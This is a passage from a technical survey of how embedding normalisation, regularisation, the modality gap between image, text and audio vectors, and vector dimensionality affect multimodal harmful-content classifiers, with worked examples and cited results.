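where φ is the angle between the item and the weight vector. Since the cosine can't exceed 1, the length of *w* limits how confident the head can be. The toy head has weights of 20 and 20, so ‖*w*‖ = 28.3, and no item can score above σ(28.3 − 27) = 0.78.

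Real heads may need much larger weights. Suppose harmless items have a cosine of 0.25 with the head's direction and harmful ones 0.30. To score the harmless items 0.12 and the harmful ones 0.88, the head must produce totals of −2 and +2 before the sigmoid. Turning a difference of 0.05 into a difference of 4 requires a weight vector of length 4/0.05 = 80. The bias is then −22, which puts the boundary at a cosine of 0.275.

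Regularisation works against this. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear head, typically minimises

½‖*w*‖² + *C* × (sum of the losses on all training items)

The first term penalises large weights, and a smaller *C* makes the penalty count for more. The software library scikit-learn sets *C* to 1 by default. The table shows what this formula gives for *n* training items, half of them harmful, if every item has exactly one of the two cosines above.

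| *C* × *n* | Length of *w* | Harmless score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 53 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 27,000 | 80 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 120 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With 1,000 labelled items and the default setting, the head separates the classes perfectly but gives every item a score near 0.5. The AUROC is 1 in every row, so it doesn't show the problem. If only 1% of the training items were harmful, a strong penalty would push all scores towards 0.01, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

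Such scores are badly calibrated, meaning that a given score doesn't match the share of items with that score that are harmful. Developers can partly correct this after training by fitting a multiplier and a new offset for the totals on separate labelled data. If the multiplier is positive, the ranking doesn't change. However, with real data a strong penalty also changes the direction of *w*, which rescaling the scores can't correct. As the penalty grows, *w* turns towards the line from the average harmless embedding to the average harmful one, even if a different direction would separate the classes better.

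Scaling the vectors changes the effective strength of the penalty. Multiplying every vector by *k* has the same effect on the fitted head as multiplying *C* by *k*². If raw vectors have a length of about 30, normalising them without changing *C* makes the penalty about 900 times stronger. A comparison of raw and normalised vectors at one value of *C* may therefore reflect the stronger penalty more than the loss of length information.

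Published choices of *C* vary widely. *ISBC* (2026) describes text classifiers that use *C* = 1 for several kinds of vector, each on its own scale. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) uses unit vectors with a weaker penalty, *C* = 10. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports choosing *C* between 0.01 and 10 by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) searches from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>5</sup>. A wide search like this is the safest choice for unit vectors, because the best value could easily lie above 10.

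### Raw and normalised vectors compared

Outside safety, *Wrong Organ, Right Physics* (2026) compares 17 frozen encoders on lung ultrasound. Standardising, which subtracts each feature's average over the dataset and divides by its standard deviation, helped every encoder and raised performance by 1.23 percentage points on average. Layer normalisation instead rescales the numbers within each image's vector, which also gives all vectors the same length before any learned rescaling. It scored 0.35 points below raw features. In *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA* (2025), which tested ordinary photographs, applying the encoder's final layer normalisation didn't improve a linear classifier either. These effects are small, and layer normalisation isn't quite the same as dividing a vector by its length.

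Two studies from 2026 use safety data, and they disagree. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) classifies prompts using the internal vectors of language models. Normalising raised F1, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 84.5 to 86.3, from 84.0 to 86.3 and from 87.5 to 89.3 on three models. The method tracks how a prompt's projection onto a "harm direction" changes from layer to layer. Raw vector lengths differ between layers, so normalising makes the layers comparable. A head that uses only one embedding wouldn't get this benefit.

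In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that a projection that kept vector length did better on average across 12 small language models than a score based only on angle. The projection reached an AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 0.797 at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.962 and 0.607 for the angle score. In layers 2 to 20 of the Qwen2.5 models, however, the angle score's AUROC stayed above 0.95 while the projections fell below 0.80.

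This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vector length, because the two methods also learned different directions, about 73 degrees apart. Each vector contains the largest value of each feature across all the tokens in a prompt. Adding tokens can raise these values but not lower them, so the raw score may partly reflect how many words the prompt contains.

Both studies used written prompts and vectors from inside language models. No published study seems to compare raw and normalised vectors for detecting harmful pictures or recordings in a shared space. Developers who have access to both kinds of vector should test both, searching for *C* separately for each. Some won't have the choice, because models such as the one by Zhou and colleagues return only the normalised vector.

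### Where in the pipeline to normalise

Suppose an operator wants to average the caption and photograph of the gun seller's post. The raw vectors have lengths of 13 and 5, so their average lies 8 degrees from the caption and 22 degrees from the photograph. The toy head gives this average a score of 0.61 after it is normalised. If the operator normalises the two vectors first, their average lies 15 degrees from each and scores 0.74 after a second normalisation. Normalising before averaging gives the caption and photograph equal weight, which is usually the better default unless the operator has evidence that longer vectors deserve more weight.

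The average of two unit vectors is itself shorter than 1 unless they coincide. With a cosine of *c*, its squared length is (1 + 1 + 2*c*)/4, so

length of the average = √((1 + *c*)/2)

The average of two unit vectors has length 0.97 when their cosine *c* is 0.9, 0.77 when *c* is 0.2, and zero when they are opposite. A short average therefore indicates that the parts disagree, but normalising it again removes that information. A photograph and caption with a cosine of 0.9 can end up with the same final vector as a pair with a cosine of 0.2.

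Leaving the average at its shorter length is a poor way to keep this information. For the whole toy post, the average of the three unit vectors has a length of 0.98, and skipping the second normalisation lowers the score from 0.76 to 0.62. With a weight vector of length 80, a 2% change in length could matter more. The length also depends on the number of parts. With *n* parts and a cosine of *c* between every pair, it is √((1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)/*n*), so at *c* = 0.2 it falls from 0.77 for two parts to 0.53 for ten. An operator who cares about disagreement can normalise the average and give the head the original cosine as a separate input. That cosine still needs comparing with values typical of the encoder.

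Shortening a vector raises a similar issue. Zhou and colleagues keep the first *d* numbers of the output and then normalise again. Without the second normalisation, two shortened vectors that point in the same direction but have lengths of 0.9 and 0.6 would have a dot product of 0.54, although their cosine is 1. A search system would then rank items partly by how much of their original length was in the numbers it kept.

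### Centring and whitening

In many embedding spaces, all the vectors share a large common component. The average cosine over all pairs, including each item with itself, equals the squared length of the mean vector. If the mean has a length of 0.8, two random items from a large collection therefore have a cosine of about 0.64 on average. Centring removes the common component by subtracting the mean, μ, from every vector.

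For a linear head whose bias carries no penalty, centring changes nothing, because *w*·(*u* − μ) + *b* = *w*·*u* + (*b* − *w*·μ), and training simply finds a different bias. Cosines can change drastically, however. After centring on the mean of the four toy items, the similarity between the seller's photograph and voice message drops from 0.99 to −0.51. Both lie close to the mean, so small differences now determine their directions. A system that compares cosines after centring needs a large, representative reference set and a new threshold. The centred vectors no longer have length 1 either, so distance and cosine rank items alike only after another normalisation. (Developers can also subtract a separate mean for each modality, a step that bears on the modality gap.)

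Whitening goes further than standardising each feature, because it also removes correlations between features. With Σ as the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, the whitened vector is

*z* = Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>(*u* − μ)

A linear head trained with no penalty can also undo this by adjusting its weights, so standardising and whitening affect it mainly through regularisation or by making the training calculation more stable. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* notes that badly scaled features can ruin logistic regression, and standardises them to fix this. Dividing each item's vector by its own length is different, because no fixed set of weights can reproduce it.

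Standardising unit vectors also makes them much longer. With 3,072 dimensions, a typical entry of a unit vector has a magnitude of about 0.02. Standardising raises that to about 1, and the vector's length from 1 to about 55. At a fixed *C*, this weakens the regularisation penalty at least 3,000-fold, which may explain part of any gain from standardising.

Mohammad and Bayazıt tested covariance corrections on harmful prompts. The simplest harm direction is the difference between the average harmful and harmless vectors. Their preferred method multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance within each class, which is equivalent to taking the difference after whitening the vectors. The table shows the F1 scores for three language models.

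| How the method treats covariance | Llama | Mistral | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Scales each feature separately | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| Full inverse, no regularisation | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Full inverse, with shrinkage | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Full whitening gains less than a point with regularisation and loses about 25 points without it. A covariance matrix for 4,096 features has 8.4 million distinct entries, which can rarely be estimated well from a labelled safety dataset. Some directions seem to have almost no variation in the sample, and inverting the matrix gives them enormous weight. Shrinkage prevents this by mixing in a multiple of the identity matrix, as though every direction had some minimum variation. A team with a few hundred labelled examples would risk little by leaving whitening out.

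### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Another objection is that cosines may have no fixed meaning. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear recommendation models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict a user's interest from the dot product. If a user has the vector (2, 1) and two films have (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 3 and 1, and the films have a cosine of 0. Tripling the first number for both films and dividing the user's first number by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the films' vectors become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Doing the same to the second numbers instead gives a cosine of −0.8.

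The regularisation determines whether training allows this stretching. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item vectors, every stretched version is an equally good solution, so the cosines are arbitrary. In one extreme case, each item is similar only to itself. If the penalty applies to the two sets of vectors separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those unique cosines match similarity in meaning. They expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but their derivations cover only linear models trained on dot products.

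CLIP and similar models compute their training loss from cosines, which is one of the remedies the three researchers suggest. Bouhsine argues that normalising during training removes the arbitrariness, while normalising only afterwards doesn't. The argument is broadly right, but the printed proof misses a case. If we scale the vectors for the two films in the example to length 1, then multiply their first numbers by √1.5 and their second numbers by √0.5, both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine changes from 0 to 0.5. In any real training set, many items point in varied directions, so this kind of rescaling can't keep every length at 1.

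Experiments also suggest that separately trained cosine models arrange their vectors in similar ways. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP-type models and found that, after centring, a single rotation approximately mapped one model's vectors onto another's, for both pictures and text. The cosines between pictures and text were very similar across models, but those between two pictures agreed less well. That makes sense, because the training loss compares pictures only with captions. An operator who flags pictures by their similarity to known harmful ones should therefore set the threshold again after changing the encoder, even if the new encoder matches pictures to text equally well.

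The objection applies more directly to vectors from the inner layers of a language model, which ordinary training doesn't compare by cosine. A head trained on labels can compensate for stretched features as far as its regularization penalty allows, but a filter that relies on raw cosines to stored examples can't.

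## Why text, image and audio vectors stay apart

Contrastive training pulls each picture towards its own caption, yet in most shared spaces the pictures still end up in one region and the captions in another. This separation is the modality gap. Researchers usually measure it as the difference between the average vectors of the two modalities. For *n* normalised picture vectors *x* and *n* normalised text vectors *y*, that is

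Δ = (*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n* − (*y*<sub>1</sub> + … + *y*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*

*Mind the Gap* (2022), by Liang, Zhang and colleagues, first described this gap. (They are not the team that built TikTok's system.) In CLIP, the average vector of 5,000 photographs was 0.82 from the average vector of their captions, where the maximum possible distance between two vectors is 2. The paper also reports a similar separation in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (2026), by Gupta, Reddy and colleagues, reports a gap for sound of 0.36 to 0.64 in one version of CLAP, depending on the collection of recordings. An operator therefore has to measure the gap on its own content.

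The offset within a matching pair, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, is usually longer than the gap, because the gap is the average of these offsets and averaging cancels whatever differs from pair to pair. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP's offsets on the same kind of photographs had an average length of 1.18, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.30 between a picture and its caption. The squared gap (0.82² = 0.67) is about half of the squared offset length (1.18² = 1.39). The other half varies from pair to pair, so no single correction can remove it.

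### A worked example

Suppose one axis of the space records only the modality. Every text has 0.6 on that axis and every picture has −0.6. The other axes carry the content, and that part of each vector has length 0.8, so the whole vector has length 1 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1). If *k* is the cosine between the content parts of two items, their overall cosine is 0.36 + 0.64*k* for two texts and −0.36 + 0.64*k* for a text and a picture.

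| Content | Two texts | Text and picture | After subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (*k* = 0) | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Partly shared (*k* = 0.5) | 0.68 | −0.04 | 0.5 |
| Identical (*k* = 1) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1 |

A perfectly matched text and picture have a cosine of 0.28, while two unrelated texts have 0.36. If the content averages to zero in both modalities, their means are 0.6 and −0.6 on the modality axis and zero elsewhere. Subtracting each modality's mean then leaves only the content, and rescaling the vectors to length 1 raises the matched pair's cosine to 1.

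Real encoders show the same pattern less neatly. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) found in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that CLIP rates two pictures, or two captions, as more similar than a picture and a caption. In an example from Jina AI's *The What and Why of Text Image Modality Gap in CLIP Models*, such a model can place the sentence "this is an apple" closer to a text about oranges than to a picture of an apple.

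This separation affects any filter that compares new items with stored examples. Suppose an operator stores written descriptions of weapon offers and flags everything with a cosine similarity above 0.6. In the worked example, this filter catches texts that share half their content with a description, but it flags no pictures because none can score above 0.28. A threshold low enough to catch matching pictures would flag every text on the platform. The operator has to either set a separate threshold for each combination of modalities or subtract the means first.

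### Moving a linear head to another modality

If a picture's vector equals the matching text's vector *u* plus the gap Δ, a linear head with weights *w* and bias *b* gives the picture a total of

*w*·(*u* + Δ) + *b* = (*w*·*u* + *b*) + *w*·Δ

The last term, *w*·Δ, is the same for every picture. Suppose a head trained on text gives harmful items a total of +2 and harmless ones −2, which correspond to scores of 0.88 and 0.12. If *w*·Δ is −3, harmful pictures get −1 and harmless ones −5, so at a threshold of 0.5 the head flags no pictures. If *w*·Δ is +3, the totals are 5 and 1, and it flags every picture. Recall and the false positive rate rise or fall together, as if someone had moved the threshold. The AUROC on pictures alone remains 1 in both cases, so a team that checks only AUROC would miss the fault.

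The size of the shift depends on how the head was trained. In the worked example, all the training texts have the same value on the modality axis, so a weight on that axis only adds the same offset to every text's score, as the bias does. If regularisation penalises the weights but not the bias, the best weight on that axis is zero and the shift disappears. If the head has no bias term, that weight has to supply the offset, and the offset changes sign on pictures. A mixed training set can be worse if most of the harmful examples are written comments and most of the harmless ones are photographs, because the head can then reduce its errors by treating text itself as a sign of harm.

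Zhang's team tested such transfer by training linear classifiers and small neural networks to recognise 80 kinds of object from CLIP's picture vectors, then testing them on captions. The classifiers transferred well, and subtracting each modality's mean during both training and testing generally improved the results. The team's measurements suggest that transfer worked because the gap was almost at right angles to the differences among pictures, with an average cosine of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Putting weight on the gap would therefore have done little to help a classifier tell pictures apart.

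A fixed threshold may not work even if the weight vector is almost at right angles to the gap. If the weight vector has length 80, which is plausible for a head on unit vectors, and the gap has length 0.82, an angle two degrees away from a right angle shifts the logit by 2.3. That can lower a harmful item's score from 0.88 to 0.43. The test also used everyday objects, which captions usually name, rather than harmful content. MuTox's single head for speech and writing relies on the same kind of transfer.

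Where transfer works, developers can correct an image classifier by writing sentences. Zhang and colleagues described the situations where their classifiers failed and continued training on those descriptions, which improved accuracy on the corresponding pictures with little effect on others. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) similarly trains first on CLIP's picture vectors and then on selected descriptions from a language model. A safety team could try this on a head that flags kitchen knives as weapons, but would still need real photographs to check the result.

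### Why training leaves a gap

In the worked example, every similarity between a text and a picture includes the same −0.36 term, which cancels out of the contrastive loss. The remaining factor of 0.64 shrinks every difference between similarities, which has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.01 to about 0.016. Training normally adjusts the temperature too, so it can reach the same loss with or without a gap.

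Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* that, under their assumptions, a learned temperature falls so quickly that the gap can hardly close. The gap shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/(log *t*)², where *t* is the number of training steps. At that rate, going from a thousand steps to a million would reduce the gap only to a quarter of its size.

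The gap between text and image vectors exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one image model, the average cosine similarity between two outputs was 0.99. Two encoders with different random starting parameters have different cones, so their vectors start apart. To measure the effect of this, the team trained CLIP from scratch twice. With the usual start, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting point clearly adds to the gap, but training can produce a large gap even when the vectors start close together.

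Theorists disagree about why the gap remains after training. Yi's team proved that the lowest possible loss leaves no gap, even if each modality's vectors are confined to a cone. They attribute the gap to dimension collapse, in which each modality uses only some of the available directions and the two sets of directions differ. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, produced a gap in simulations where the vectors initially varied equally in every direction, so collapse at the start can't be necessary. In their account, training first flattens each cluster along the direction of the gap. Once the pairs match well, attraction and repulsion along this direction cancel, so the gap stays. This is compatible with Yi's proof, because gradient descent can stop at a solution with almost no loss without reaching the theoretical best.

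The best evidence on temperature comes from Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They trained two encoders with identical starting parameters on altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no second modality and no initial difference. The encoders' average vectors still moved 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.07 apart at 0.09. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had already found a gap under similarly ideal conditions and proposed the name "contrastive gap".

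No encoder ranks every caption correctly, and at a low temperature, squeezing the similarities together can reduce the loss from its mistakes. Moving the modalities apart is one way to squeeze them. Suppose one picture has a similarity to a wrong caption that is 0.05 higher than to the right one, and another has the right caption ahead by 0.2. With two captions to choose from, the losses at a temperature of 0.01 are about 5.0 and 0. Halving both differences lowers the first loss to 2.6 and leaves the second near 0, so the total loss falls. At a temperature of 0.1, the same change lowers the first loss by 0.15 but raises the second by 0.19, so the total rises.

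Misranked pairs are part of the cause. In a simulation with six pairs, Liang's team found that closing the gap raised the loss when two of the pairs were mismatched, but not without them. Almost all pairs are mismatched early in training, and when Yaras and colleagues started CLIP from 100 random initialisations, the gap grew in the first ten steps every time, by about 0.15 on average.

Image and text vectors also stay apart because captions describe only part of what an image shows. A photograph may show a street with forty objects, while its caption mentions only a dog. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of digits that varied in colour, thickness and size, and changed only how many of these attributes the captions named. More complete captions gave a smaller gap, and when the captions were complete, training closed even a large initial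 gap. With web pictures, removing half or three-quarters of each caption widened the gap.

The team then continued training a model on the shortened captions after it had been trained on full ones. The gap grew much more when they froze the temperature than when they let it change. This suggests that widening the gap is another way for training to lower the model's confidence when the right caption is uncertain.

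Mager's digits show that a gap can form even when neither modality contains more information than the other. Uncertainty could still be a cause, because random cropping and noise remove different details from each copy. The explanations are probably all parts of one process. Training starts with whatever gap the random initial parameters created. Incomplete captions then cause misranked pairs, a low temperature increases the loss from those pairs, and separating the modalities reduces that loss.

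### Correcting the vectors after training

The simplest remedy is to shift each modality's vectors so that their averages match. For a linear head, this is the same as giving each modality its own bias. It can't change the ranking of items within a modality, but it puts the scores for images and texts on a common scale.

The sets used to compute the averages need a similar mix of content. Suppose there is no gap between modalities, and harmful and harmless items have totals of +2 and −2 in both. Suppose also that half of the reference texts are harmful, but only 1% of the reference pictures are. The average total is then 0 for texts and −1.96 for pictures. After subtraction, harmless pictures have a total of −0.04 and a score of 0.49, almost at the threshold. Harmless items from both modalities, or pictures with their own captions, would make a safer reference set.

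Shifting vectors is riskier when a system compares pictures with text directly. Yi's team tested three corrections on CLIP in zero-shot classification, which assigns each picture to the class name with the most similar vector. The table shows the angle between the average picture vector and the average text vector, and the percentage accuracy on two standard image collections.

| Correction | CIFAR-100: angle | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet: angle | ImageNet: accuracy |
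|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2° | 65.2 | 71.0° | 63.3 |
| Shifting the averages | 30.5° | 54.5 | 51.7° | 60.4 |
| Removing dimensions | 73.2° | 6.4 | 69.7° | 49.5 |
| Projecting onto shared directions | 30.4° | 64.5 | 50.4° | 62.5 |

Removing the dimensions that separate the modalities can reduce accuracy, even when there are few of them. Schrodi and colleagues could tell all pictures from all texts using just two dimensions, but those two also strongly influence which items are neighbours. When the team set them to zero, accuracy fell sharply, and normalising again recovered only part of the loss. Projection estimates which directions pictures and texts both use and discards the rest. It works better, but still lowers accuracy by about one point here.

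Chowers and colleagues avoid most of the damage from shifting by first keeping only the part of the gap at right angles to the differences among the texts. Moving every text along that direction changes its squared distance to a given picture by the same amount, so the nearest text stays the same. The proof covers plain distances, but normalising the shifted vectors again could still change the order.

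### Changing the loss or the space

Retraining offers more control. Mager's team proposes a loss called xNCE, which swaps some pictures with their captions before comparing them, so that a picture is sometimes compared with other pictures. Separating the modalities then no longer makes the task easier. The team fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs with several losses. The last column shows how well a linear head recognised objects in pictures (mean average precision, out of 100).

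| Training | Distance between averages | Right caption ranked first, % | ImageNet accuracy, % | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8 | 51.9 | 18.2 |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 75.8 | 54.0 | 17.9 |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 75.2 | 46.3 | 28.9 |
| Standard loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 49.7 | 15.5 | 70.5 |

Swapping 1% of pairs removes most of the distance between image and text vectors and slightly improves zero-shot accuracy. A linear classifier can still tell pictures from texts 74% of the time, where 50% is chance. A high temperature closes the gap almost completely but ruins zero-shot classification.

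The last column seems the most relevant to a safety head, and its scores are much higher at the high temperature, but the training setup may explain part of the difference. Low-temperature training packs the vectors close together, and Mager and colleagues trained every linear head at the same fixed learning rate while the encoder was still changing, so the low scores may partly reflect heads whose weights never grew large enough. When Yaras's team trained CLIP with different temperature schedules and with swapping, a smaller gap improved retrieval but had no obvious effect on linear heads. How evenly the vectors spread over the space was a better predictor of the linear heads' results.

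Two other methods also affect how spread out the vectors are. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) adds a loss that pushes items of the same modality apart, and reports a smaller gap and better zero-shot and linear classification. *TeMo* (2026) varies the temperature with each pair's similarity and adds comparisons within each modality, and reports better results than earlier ways of adapting the temperature.

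The simplex method from Gupta's team replaces the usual sphere of unit vectors with a simplex, where every entry is zero or positive and the entries sum to 1, like a set of probabilities. The team froze CLAP and FLAVA, a model for images and text, and trained small adapters to produce such vectors. Similarity depends on half the sum of the absolute differences between entries, so (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) are 0.1 apart. Rotating or reflecting all the vectors on a sphere leaves their cosine similarities unchanged. The simplex removes most of this freedom, and the team argues that this forces both modalities to use the same coordinates.

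The method cut the distance between averages by 97% to 99% on five collections of captioned recordings and pictures. Much of that reduction comes from the scale of the space. A simplex vector that spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 entries has a length of 0.03, so even different items can be a tiny distance apart. Gupta and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the distance between averages by the typical spread within each modality.

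On Clotho, a collection of captioned sounds, their simplest simplex adapter cut the distance about 90-fold, from 0.640 to 0.007, but the relative gap fell only from 0.748 to 0.468 because the spread also shrank almost 60-fold. The fairest comparison is with the same adapter on a sphere. With a two-layer adapter, the relative gap on Clotho was nearly the same on the simplex (0.336) as on the sphere (0.353). It was larger on the simplex for the picture collection Flickr30k (0.324 against 0.277) and smaller for the other three collections. The team's more elaborate ReTreever adapter did better, with a relative gap of 0.181 on Clotho against 0.443 for a similar adapter on a sphere.

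ReTreever scored higher than its counterpart on a sphere at finding sounds from text in one collection (0.535 against 0.464), but lower at finding COCO pictures (0.694 against 0.708). The team didn't train a harm classifier on the vectors. Anyone who does should rescale them first, because the vectors have so little spread that ordinary regularisation could keep all the classifier's scores close to the same value.

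### Whether a smaller gap is better

Across 98 models, Schrodi's team found that models with a larger gap tended to perform slightly better. Larger models and training sets explain this, and once the team controlled for such factors, models with a smaller gap tended to perform better. The gap affected performance much less than model size did, so an operator choosing an encoder would learn more by testing candidates on the operator's own labelled data than by measuring their gaps.

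Robustness is a stronger reason to close the gap. Chowers's team added noise to text vectors and measured how often a picture's nearest text stayed the same. Closing the gap made changes rarer on every model they tested, without reducing accuracy on clean data. It also helped when they rounded the vectors to save storage and when they rephrased the answers in a test of questions about pictures. A filter that compares uploads with written descriptions of banned content could benefit similarly. A linear head wouldn't, because subtracting a constant from its inputs and correcting the bias doesn't change its response to noise.

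Liang's team found that widening the gap made CLIP less likely to give offensive labels to photographs of faces. The label options included offensive ones such as "criminal" and "gorilla". Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels in all seven racial groups, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern faces. Crime-related labels increased when the gap was too small, and animal labels increased when it was too large, so an operator who adjusts the gap to fix one category of error needs to check the others again. On the Hateful Memes test, even the best adjustment raised accuracy only from 58.00% to 58.11%.

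## How many dimensions a safety classifier needs

Gemini Embedding 2 represents every item with 3,072 numbers, while some text encoders use fewer than 1,000. Many models let an operator keep only the first few hundred. A longer vector can hold finer distinctions, but it takes more storage, and a classifier head trained on it has more weights and so needs more labelled examples. For a trained head, a few hundred dimensions are probably enough for common kinds of harm. There is much less evidence on rare and subtle harms.

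### Chance similarity

Two unrelated items can have similar vectors by chance, and this happens more often in fewer dimensions. Suppose every vector has length 1 and a random direction. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second vector is the second vector's first number. The squares of that vector's *d* numbers add up to 1 and, because its direction is random, each averages 1/*d*. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*.

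| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | A threshold of 0.25, in standard deviations | Unrelated pairs above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.0025% |
| 3,072 | 0.018 | 14 | Practically none |

If a filter flagged everything with a cosine similarity above 0.25 to one known harmful example, a million unrelated items would produce about 22,000 false flags at 64 dimensions and about 25 at 256. More dimensions also leave room for more categories. Among ten random category directions in 64 dimensions, on average one of the 45 pairs would have a cosine similarity above 0.25. In 256 dimensions, about 280 categories would be needed to produce one such pair on average.

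Real embeddings aren't random. They often share a large common component, so the cosines of unrelated items may centre on 0.6 rather than 0, and a threshold of 0.25 would then flag nearly everything. They also vary much more in some directions than in others. If the vectors are centred and a share λ<sub>*i*</sub> of their variance lies along direction *i*, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

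√(λ<sub>1</sub>² + λ<sub>2</sub>² + … + λ<sub>*d*</sub>²)

Suppose 90% of the variance in a 3,072-dimensional space is spread evenly over 100 directions, and the rest is spread evenly over the others. The cosine similarity between random vectors then has a standard deviation of 0.09, the same as in a 123-dimensional space with variance spread evenly over every direction.

The text model Stella outputs up to 8,192 numbers. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (Ponel, Polignano and colleagues, 2026) found that Stella's average score stayed constant with only the first 1,024, so the extra numbers apparently added no useful directions. A single-matrix projector can't add any, however many numbers it outputs.

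Extra dimensions also don't help when two items really are similar, like the two gun photographs in the toy example. An operator who relies on raw cosines should therefore set the threshold from similarities measured on harmless uploads, not from 1/√*d*.

### More weights need more labels

A linear head on *d* dimensions has *d* weights and a bias. Without regularisation, it can fit any labels, even random ones, on up to *d* + 1 items, unless the items' embeddings are affinely dependent. A perfect fit to 2,000 labelled items on 3,072 dimensions is therefore no evidence that the head will classify new items correctly. On 256 dimensions, a perfect fit to that many items would almost never happen by chance.

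A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose harmful and harmless embeddings form two round clouds whose centres lie *s* = 3 standard deviations apart. With unlimited labels, a linear head would reach an AUROC of 0.98. A real team has to estimate the two centres from *n* labelled items in each class, and every dimension adds a little error to the estimated direction between them. A head that uses this direction separates the classes by about

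*s*² / √(*s*² + 2*d*/*n*)

standard deviations. Shortening the vectors reduces *d*, but it may also discard part of the difference between the classes. The last column of the table supposes that it lowers *s* from 3 to 2.4.

| Labelled items per class | AUROC, 3,072 dimensions | AUROC, 256 dimensions, nothing lost | AUROC, 256 dimensions, *s* = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
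| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With 100 labels per class, the short vector is better even if it loses a fifth of the separation, but with 10,000 the long one is better. Extra dimensions usually hurt accuracy less than this in practice, because real embeddings vary mainly in fewer directions and regularisation limits the weights. But a team with only a few dozen examples of a new kind of harm could reasonably start with a short vector and move to a longer one as it collects more labels.

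Hidden layers make the problem worse. A first layer with 512 units has about 1.6 million weights on 3,072 dimensions, against 131,000 on 256.

### Matryoshka training

Ordinary training gives an encoder no reason to put the most useful information first, so cutting off the end of a vector may remove something important. Matryoshka training, named after nested Russian dolls, gives it one. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *KaLM-Embedding-V2*, use it for a text model with 896 dimensions. Each training step works as follows:

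1. The encoder computes the full vector for every item in the batch.
2. The program makes shorter copies that keep only the first 512, 256, 128 or 64 numbers.
3. It computes the contrastive loss separately at each of the five lengths, using cosine similarities between vectors of that length.
4. It adds the five losses, each with its own weight, and adjusts the encoder to reduce the total.

The total loss is

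*L* = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> α<sub>*d*</sub> *L*<sup>(*d*)</sup>

where *L*<sup>(*d*)</sup> is the loss on the first *d* numbers. The weights α<sub>*d*</sub> are 1.0 for the full vector, then 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the shorter ones. The 700th number in the vector affects only the first of these losses. The 30th affects all five, with a combined weight of 1.7, and it has to help match items even when only 63 other numbers are available. Training therefore moves whatever helps with the most pairs towards the front. Afterwards, a single run of the encoder gives every size, and the operator only has to cut the vector and normalise it again.

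Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SMEC* that the method makes training less stable, because the losses at different lengths produce gradients of very different sizes on the same parameters, and that cutting the vector at a fixed point can discard useful numbers. Their alternative halves the vector one step at a time and learns which numbers to keep. At 128 dimensions it beat the best earlier method by 1.9 points on OpenAI's text embeddings and by 1.1 on another model's, but they tested it only on search.

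For a safety filter, the bigger concern is which distinctions the first numbers capture. If a distinction helps with very few training pairs, such as that between a real gun and a good replica, training does little to push it into the first 256 numbers. Ponel's team also thinks the later numbers carry the finer distinctions, though they didn't test this directly.

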